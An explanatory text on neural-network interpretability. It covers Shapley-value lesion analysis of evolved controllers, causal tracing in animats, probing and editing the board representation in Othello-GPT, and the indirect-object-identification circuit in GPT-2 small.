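The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide what a group achieves among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) applied it to lesions in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The neurons or connections are the players in a cooperative game, and $v(S)$ is the system's performance when the parts in the set $S$ are intact and all others are lesioned.

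Start with every part lesioned and restore them one at a time in some order. Credit each part with the change in performance when it comes back. If $S$ is the set of parts already restored, part $i$ gets

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The credits add up to the difference between the intact system and the fully lesioned one, because every intermediate value of $v$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But the order matters, since a part may help only if another is already there. The Shapley value $\gamma_i$ is therefore the average credit over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ parts. A given set $S$ comes before part $i$, with the remaining parts after it, in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of those orders. So

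$$\gamma_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i(S)$$

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for games in which the empty group achieves nothing, this is the only division that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group achieves.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- Null player: a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.
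- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two scores, a part's share is the sum of its shares in each.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) prefer the Shapley value to methods that minimise prediction error, partly because it gives a unique answer.

For "a OR b", the two parts can be restored in two orders. Restoring a first raises performance from 0 to 1, and restoring b then adds nothing. In the other order, b adds 1 and a adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, whereas single lesions give both parts a value of 0.

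For "a AND b" the second part to return always gets the credit, so the values are again 1/2 each. The Shapley value cannot tell the two systems apart. An additional measure can, by comparing what the pair contributes jointly with what each part contributes while the other is lesioned:

$$I_{ab} = \gamma_{(ab)} - \gamma_{a}^{\,b\text{ lesioned}} - \gamma_{b}^{\,a\text{ lesioned}}$$

In the OR system this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a sign of redundancy. In the AND system it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because neither part is useful alone.

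| System | Loss from lesioning a alone, b alone | Shapley values of a, b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| a AND b | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| a only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The exact calculation requires measuring performance under every combination of lesions, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. For larger systems, researchers sample random orderings of the parts and average each part's credit over them, which gives an unbiased estimate. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) reports successful analyses of foragers with up to 100 neural elements.

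Another solution is to train a statistical model on the results of lesions already performed and use it to predict the results of the rest. Kaufman and colleagues did this with data on *C. elegans*, a small worm in which biologists had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser. The data covered 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs. One pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average worms found attractive chemicals more successfully without it. Other experiments had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

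The values also indicate how widely a task is spread across the network. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin made foragers stand still on food for an exact number of steps, from one to six, before they could eat it. In successful agents, the contributions were spread more evenly across neurons when the wait was longer. The foraging task was otherwise the same, so the researchers attribute the difference to counting.

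### A harmful cut that a second cut repairs

Single lesions can miss redundant parts, and they can also mislead when one part counteracts another. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found the second problem in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, where they studied a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and tries not to get shot.

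A separate network compressed each of two successive game frames into six numbers. The evolved network took these 12 numbers as input and chose among six actions. Evolution changed its wiring as well as its weights, and the final network had only 19 neurons and 51 connections. Its mean score was 337, more than twice the 148 of random play but far below the human average of 1,652. When the researchers replaced the game input with noise, the same network scored 175, and when they shuffled its weights, it scored 129.

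They then ablated each neuron by disabling all its connections, and also cut each connection separately. Ablating neuron 0 had almost no effect, even though it disabled all eleven of the neuron's connections, including the one from the neuron to itself. But cutting only that self-connection did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

An opposing input explains the discrepancy. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 raises neuron 0's activity, and neuron 0's connection to itself lowers it. In the intact network the two roughly cancel out, and the network selects other actions. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stands still too often. If the connection from −4 is also removed, as happens when the whole neuron is ablated, nothing drives neuron 0 and the player performs normally.

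A simplified calculation shows how multiple lesions reveal this. Keep the rest of the network intact, and let performance be 0 if the player freezes and 1 otherwise. It freezes only when the input is present and the self-connection is missing:

| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Restoring the self-connection changes nothing if it returns first and raises performance from 0 to 1 if it returns after the input, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. Restoring the input lowers performance from 1 to 0 if it returns first and changes nothing if it returns second, so its value is −1/2. The two values add up to zero because removing both is harmless. Cutting only the input would suggest that it plays no part, since performance would stay at 1.

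Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the full network. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, and the connection from −4 had a large negative value. They also ranked neuron 0 as the most influential neuron. The two opposing connections explain why ablating neuron 0 is harmless when the rest of the network is intact, but they explain less clearly why the neuron as a whole ranks so high. Its value must come mostly from combinations in which other neurons are damaged too.

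The researchers also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations among the neurons' activities. Lesions that disturbed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, which could easily have given false confidence in the ranking from single lesions. The disturbance had no such relationship with the Shapley values. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found that a neuron's own activity can also be a poor guide to its importance, because the rest of the network transforms that activity before it affects the output.

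Neuroscientists use the term "paradoxical lesion effect" when a second lesion undoes the harm from a first. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague described in cats in 1966. One explanation is that the first lesion upsets the balance between two competing brain regions and the second restores it. The Space Invaders network supports the idea that competition alone can produce the effect, because its weights were fixed and it could not have recovered by relearning. It also suggests how such competition can arise, since evolution added a connection that cancelled the unhelpful input when removing the input would have been simpler.

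It is less certain how common these effects are. Fakhar and Hilgetag found many of them in the same network, but they estimated the interactions from 100 random orders instead of 1,000 and examined only pairs beyond an arbitrary threshold.

### Limits of contribution scores

The analysis takes a lot of computation. To estimate the Shapley values of 19 neurons and 51 connections, Fakhar and Hilgetag tested about 70,000 combinations of lesions and played 16 games with each, for a total of more than a million games. Measuring interactions between pairs takes even more computation.

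The results also depend on the type of lesion. Clamping a command neuron on produces the opposite behaviour to clamping it off, so "removing" it has no single effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag cut connections, whereas Saggie-Wexler and colleagues randomised a neuron's firing while preserving its average rate. In functional contribution analysis, the type of lesion strongly affects both the contributions and the accuracy of the predictions. Weaker disturbances give better predictions, and as the disturbances shrink, the contributions tend towards values that reflect the neurons' importance in normal operation.

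Shapley values have a related problem. When parts are restored in random order, each part returns, on average, while half of the others are still missing. Much of its score therefore comes from badly damaged networks, whose activity may be unlike the intact network's. Including these damaged networks is useful for finding backups, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much the part matters in normal play.

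Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that even an accurate score does not show what a part computes. They used the scores to decide where to look, but understood the self-connection only after examining the activity of the neurons involved. In the foragers, only the experiment with the moved food showed that similar command neurons were using different information.

### Tracing the causes of one action

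A contribution score averages over many lesions and many moments of behaviour. Researchers can also study what caused a particular action at a particular moment. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) does this for evolved agents called animats, which move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. An animat has at most eight nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes), each of which is on or off. The researchers knew which state follows each possible state, so they could calculate causes without lesioning anything.

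For a motor state $y_t$ at time $t$, the method looks for the earlier node states $x_{t-1}$ that $y_t$ makes more probable. In simplified form, the strength of the link is

$$\alpha = \min_{\Psi}\log_2\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid y_t)}{\Psi\big(p(x_{t-1}\mid y_t)\big)}$$

Here $\Psi$ is a split of the nodes into separate groups that are treated as independent. The minimum over the possible splits is only what the whole link adds beyond its parts. The cause is the set of earlier states with the greatest strength.

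In one example, an animat moved right, which requires motor 1 to be off and motor 2 on. Motor 1 was off because one sensor and one hidden node had been on, with a strength of 1.415 bits, or a probability ratio of about 2.7. Motor 2 was on because the same sensor had been on and two other hidden nodes had been off. The other sensor was connected to both motors but played no part. When the animat moved right again 17 steps later, that other sensor's state did help cause the movement. An average score for the sensor would have hidden this difference.

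Juel and colleagues then traced the causes of those causes back for up to 15 steps, or until only sensors remained. They compared animats that had evolved on a basic task with two sensors, on the same task with one sensor, and on a harder task with two. With one sensor, an animat has to use memory to make up for the missing information, and only 11 of 50 populations reached 80 per cent success. In these successful animats, hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causal strength than in the basic condition. Chains of causes also lasted longer in the one-sensor and harder-task conditions than in the basic one. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, so a wiring diagram would have shown little about how the causes of movement differed.

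The calculation is practical only because the networks are tiny. Eight binary nodes have 256 possible states, but the largest foragers have 50 nodes, and so about 10¹⁵ states. Tracing causal chains also raises a philosophical problem that Juel and colleagues leave open, which is that the cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final outcome. A falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

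## A transformer that predicts legal Othello moves

The evolved controllers were small enough for researchers to lesion every neuron and many combinations of neurons. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of Othello games, has about 25 million parameters, so in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) started with a hypothesis instead. A person needs to know the current board position to make a legal move, so Li and colleagues looked for that position in the network's activations.

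Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and a disc can change colour many times during a game.

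The game records list only the squares played, such as E3, without colours or flips. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and the input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained a network with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained another copy on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

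### Testing for legal moves

At every step of games held out from training, the researchers checked whether the network's top-ranked move was legal:

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.01% |
| Trained on random games, one opening withheld | 0.02% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Untrained | 93.29% |

The untrained network shows that neither the architecture nor an easy test explains the result. The withheld opening tests for memorisation. Black has four possible first moves, so removing every game that begins with C5 from the training data takes away a quarter of the game tree. The network still predicted legal moves in test games it could not have stored. Some of the boards in those games may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, not boards. This control does not exclude the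 possibility that the network uses rules of thumb, which can work well on new games.

The test is also lenient, since it checks only one move per position. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Passes also make prediction harder. A player who cannot move is skipped, and the record does not mark this, so the network has to infer whose turn it is. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that 99.94 per cent of top predictions were legal overall, but only 98.67 per cent after a pass.

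### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe receives the residual stream $x$ at the latest move, after a chosen layer. The linear version is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

It gives each of the three states a score that is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The nonlinear version has a hidden layer:

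$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum can pick out. These are the error rates, in per cent, on examples the probes had not seen:

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, network trained on random games | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, network trained on random games |
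|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent, only slightly better than that of linear probes on an untrained network, while the nonlinear probes' error rate fell as low as 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

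### Whether the probe does the work

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the nonlinear Othello probes might themselves compute the board from traces of the moves in the activations. A short program can compute the board from the moves, so a probe with a hidden layer might be able to do so too.

The untrained network provides part of the answer. It also carries traces of the moves, so a probe that could play out the game from such traces should succeed there too, but the probe's error rate was about 26 per cent. Training clearly changed something, but it may only have made the record of moves easier to read, with the probe still computing the flips.

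Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict those labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Probe results are more convincing when accuracy on the real property is much higher than on the control task.

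Amnesic probing, from Yanai Elazar and colleagues in 2021, tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats this until no linear classifier can predict the property. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations. If its behaviour changes more than it does after deleting the same number of random directions, the network was using the property. The method removes only linear information, so it could not have shown whether the network uses a board that only nonlinear probes can read.

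Li and colleagues changed the model's internal representation of the board instead of deleting it. This is a more demanding test because their hypothesis then predicts exactly which moves should become legal and which illegal.

### Editing one disc

The edit works as follows:

1. Run the network on a partial game and use the probes to read the board $B$ from its activations.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, for example turning a white disc on E6 black. Call the new board $B'$.
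3. Keep the probe fixed and measure how far its output is from $B'$ with a loss $\mathcal{L}$. Move the activations a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeat until the probe reports $B'$:
$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$
4. Let the network compute the next layer, make the same edit there, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that are legal on $B'$.

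The edits have to continue at later layers because they change only the latest position in the record. The earlier positions still carry information about the original board, and attention heads can copy it back to the latest position. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe's output had returned to the original colour. After further edits, the change persisted. The starting layer also matters, because the first layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, and an edit near the end leaves too few layers to compute moves from the changed board.

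Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. If $N$ moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Starting the edits at layer 4 worked best:

| Edited board | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
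| Unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. An average of 0.12 therefore means the predictions were entirely correct for at least 94 per cent of reachable boards. For unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97 per cent.

The unreachable boards provide the stronger evidence. On a reachable board, the edit might succeed by making the activations look like those from some other game. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network must be able to combine the states of individual squares in ways that never occurred in training.

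Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top-ranked move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect, because the players chose their moves in order to win.

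A line of discs works like an AND gate, since the move needs both the opponent's discs in between and the player's own disc at the end. But a move is legal if any of up to eight lines meets this condition, so together the lines work like an OR gate. When a move flips discs along several lines, changing one line doesn't change the prediction. Editing one square at a time therefore misses redundant lines, just as single knockouts missed redundant instructions in Avida.

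### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0 per cent accuracy, and nonlinear ones 98.7 per cent. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent.

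The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If the network represents "mine" along one direction and whose turn it is along another, then "black" is an exclusive-or of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute but a probe with a hidden layer can. The objection to nonlinear probes was therefore probably half right, because the probe had to convert the network's variables into colours, though it did not have to work out the flips.

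With linear probes, the edit becomes a single addition at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. To flip a disc from yours to mine, the researchers added that square's "mine" direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent and 2.72 for no edit. When they erased a disc, adding a direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent.

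Linear directions also make it easier to trace where the information comes from, because a researcher can measure how much each component adds to the residual stream along a given direction. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the network computes which squares are empty. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the network can identify the empty squares from past moves alone, and the first layer's attention heads supply those moves. A probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8 per cent accurate before those heads and 98.9 per cent after them.

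Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. This supports the view that the network uses "mine" and "yours" as variables. The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting that direction for one such disc, to represent it as not flipped, reduced the errors on the corresponding board from 1.69 to 0.49.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. The rules are the same for both players, so absolute colours are of little use for predicting the next move, even though black and white seem natural to someone looking at a board. The failure of the first linear probes showed only that colour was the wrong variable for a linear probe. The successful edits had not revealed this, because gradient descent could find a way to flip a disc even with the less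 suitable labels, so an edit can work even when the network does not use the experimenter's variables.

Describing squares as "mine" or "yours" may also be incomplete. A separate linear probe for every square treats "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated, although they share a concept. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) therefore treats squares and colours as distinct concepts underlying the many probe directions. Other methods learn the relevant subspace from interventions.

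### A bag of heuristics

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT cannot do this, because each update depends on the one before and a game can have 60 moves, while the network has only eight layers. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed that it had instead learned to work out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are individually unreliable but usually right in combination.

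*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played A4. The rule does not depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, counting from zero, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

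They then checked whether the neurons do what the trees suggest. For each square, they chose a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, and ablated the neurons whose trees respond to it. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal (the targets) with positions where another pattern did (the controls). For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the targets and 0.76 per cent of the controls. The effect is selective, but in most cases the network still gave the move a fair probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also uses mechanisms they have not found.

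Local rules and an internal board are compatible, since the network may use some rules to fill in the board and others to turn the board into a list of moves. The two explanations would conflict only if the rules bypassed the board. Some evidence suggests that they do late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the network may not need the complete board to predict them. But editing the board still worked in this phase, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to predict moves late in the game, and at least one of them uses the board.

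### A board on which discs never flip

Much of an Othello board is predictable without any knowledge of flipping. In the October 2026 reanalysis, Garg gave classifiers the move number and a record of which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, but no information about flips and nothing from the network. This input amounts to a board on which every disc keeps its first colour. The classifiers predicted the state of the real board with about 80 per cent accuracy.

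Garg treats this accuracy as a floor and asks how much of the remaining room a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board.

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share recovered, $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
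| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colours is less accurate than a baseline that records who played on each square and never flips a disc. The original probe reached 79.6 per cent at best, which is also no better than this baseline. A list of who played where is enough to explain an accuracy near 80 per cent, so that accuracy doesn't show that the network tracks the game.

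The middle row is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues than it looks, because Garg trained the probes on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used, about 4,700 per square, and treats the results as lower bounds. If the floor stayed at 0.80, the original nonlinear probe, with its error rate of 1.7 per cent, would close roughly 90 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

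The result for mine and yours shows that training did more than make the record of moves easier to read. A linear classifier given this record directly is about 80 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the network's activations is 99 per cent accurate, so the network must have computed most of the effects of flipping before the probe reads them. The comparison does not show how the network computes these effects. A baseline that guessed the flips using rules of thumb would be more accurate than the linear classifier, as Garg points out, so the result is compatible with a bag of heuristics.

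### What kind of world model

Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. For the world model to count as learned, it must not be possible to compute that state directly from the input with an equally simple function. The mine/yours board appears to qualify. The definition concerns the network's internals and does not require perfect behaviour or an elegant computation of the board state.

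Replications suggest that the finding extends beyond one network and one set of rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear probes trained on one game worked nearly as well for editing a network's representation of another game's board as probes trained on that other game. The networks therefore seem to represent the boards of different games in a shared format.

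Other researchers test for a world model by looking at the network's behaviour. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after each of them. By this standard, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) finds a large difference between the two original networks. When the experimenters replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship network failed immediately. Li and colleagues had decoded the board from the championship network with an error rate as low as 9.4 per cent, so being able to decode most of the board does not guarantee that a network can cope with unusual play.

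Performance also drops when a network has to look further ahead. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game. With the full set of random games, the models made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time for a single move, but between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent of the time when they had to generate two. Yuan and Søgaard still think their results support an internal board more strongly than the earlier probes did, because the different models learned very similar board features.

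*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a small amount of data. The network's predictions tended to follow the set of legal next moves, whereas they should have followed the board if the board were its main way of organising the game. This result is compatible with the editing experiments, since a network can use the board to find legal moves and still rely on the moves themselves when it learns a new task. But it weakens the expectation that a network with an internal board will use that board on new problems.

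Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that using a representation and acquiring a new one are separate abilities. Wu imagines two systems that find routes equally well on the same map of six places. When both receive a full report of the connections in a different environment, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, the edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board to predict legal moves, but not whether it could work out the board of an unfamiliar game from observation.

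## GPT-2 small and the name that completes a sentence

Researchers trained Othello-GPT on one game with known rules, so they knew what to look for inside it, but GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, and nobody knew in advance which variables it would use for a particular kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore chose one narrow behaviour and worked backwards from the model's output. They gave the model sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Their explanation is a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Later researchers have tested many methods on this circuit and, in the process, found several weaknesses in it.

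### The task and the altered sentences

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They used each template with the first two names in both orders, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the first name or always the second.

They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" in this example. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. At that value the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the same model on this task. The gap between 80 and 99.3 per cent probably arises because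 the logit difference ignores every word except the two names. The circuit therefore explains how the model ranks one name above the other, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

For the contrasting input, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These ABC sentences have the same grammar, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over ABC sentences from the same template. An average over the original sentences would have preserved useful information, because they all repeat a name.

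### Path patching from the output backwards

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding something to the residual stream that raises or lowers a name's logit, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ordinary activation patching mixes these effects. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its ABC version, and save all the activations.
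2. Run it on the original sentence again. Give the sender its ABC output, hold every other head at its original output, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run it on the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The MLPs are free to respond in the second run, so a "direct" path may pass through them.

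In path patching, the receiver can also be just the query, key or value input to a head. The head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. Good matches get high attention weights, and the head copies information, called the value, from those positions.

Wang and colleagues began with the model's output as the receiver. Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference. The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. From the end of the sentence, these heads give "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. The researchers then calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the head's top five output tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The heads evidently copy whatever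 name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads protect the model from heavy penalties in training for being confident and wrong.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers call these four S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, John. The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John".

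They could tell the name movers to avoid a particular name or to avoid a particular position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using different names in the same positions scrambles the name signal but leaves the position signal alone. Exchanging the first two names reverses the position signal. These are the resulting logit differences:

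| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The logit difference is roughly $2.31p + 0.99t$, so the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. When both signals are reversed, the logit difference favors "John" about as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

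The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching to their values identified two kinds. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one. Researchers already knew induction heads from repeated text, where they help a model continue a pattern. After "A B … A", they attend to B and predict it again. They rely on previous token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. In this circuit, though, induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Reversing the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as reversing it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

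These are the circuit's seven classes, in the order in which information passes through them:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after first "John" | first "John" | records the preceding token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | word after first "John" | signals the same by another route |
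| S-inhibition | 4 | end | second "John" | steers name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | end | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | end | "Mary" | lowers the name's score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | end | varies | copies names when name movers are ablated |

Together they amount to a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

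The account leaves out the MLPs, which the model also needs. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but ablating all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues also did not work out how an induction head turns what it reads into a position signal.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

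- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the whole model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: the two should also respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality: every part $v$ should matter in some condition. There should be a set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference, as measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$.

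In the "a OR b" system, part a alone is a faithful but incomplete circuit, because removing a from both the circuit and the system stops only the circuit from working. A circuit with both parts is still minimal in this sense, because each part is essential once the other is gone.

The circuit of 26 heads was fairly faithful. Its logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. Every head also passed the minimality test, although the threshold was only 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

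Completeness was harder to establish, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model responded similarly. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing heads that greatly widened the gap between the circuit and the model. Some of these sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score. The sets mixed heads from several classes and revealed no obvious missing part of the circuit.

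Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. The smaller circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have looked better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

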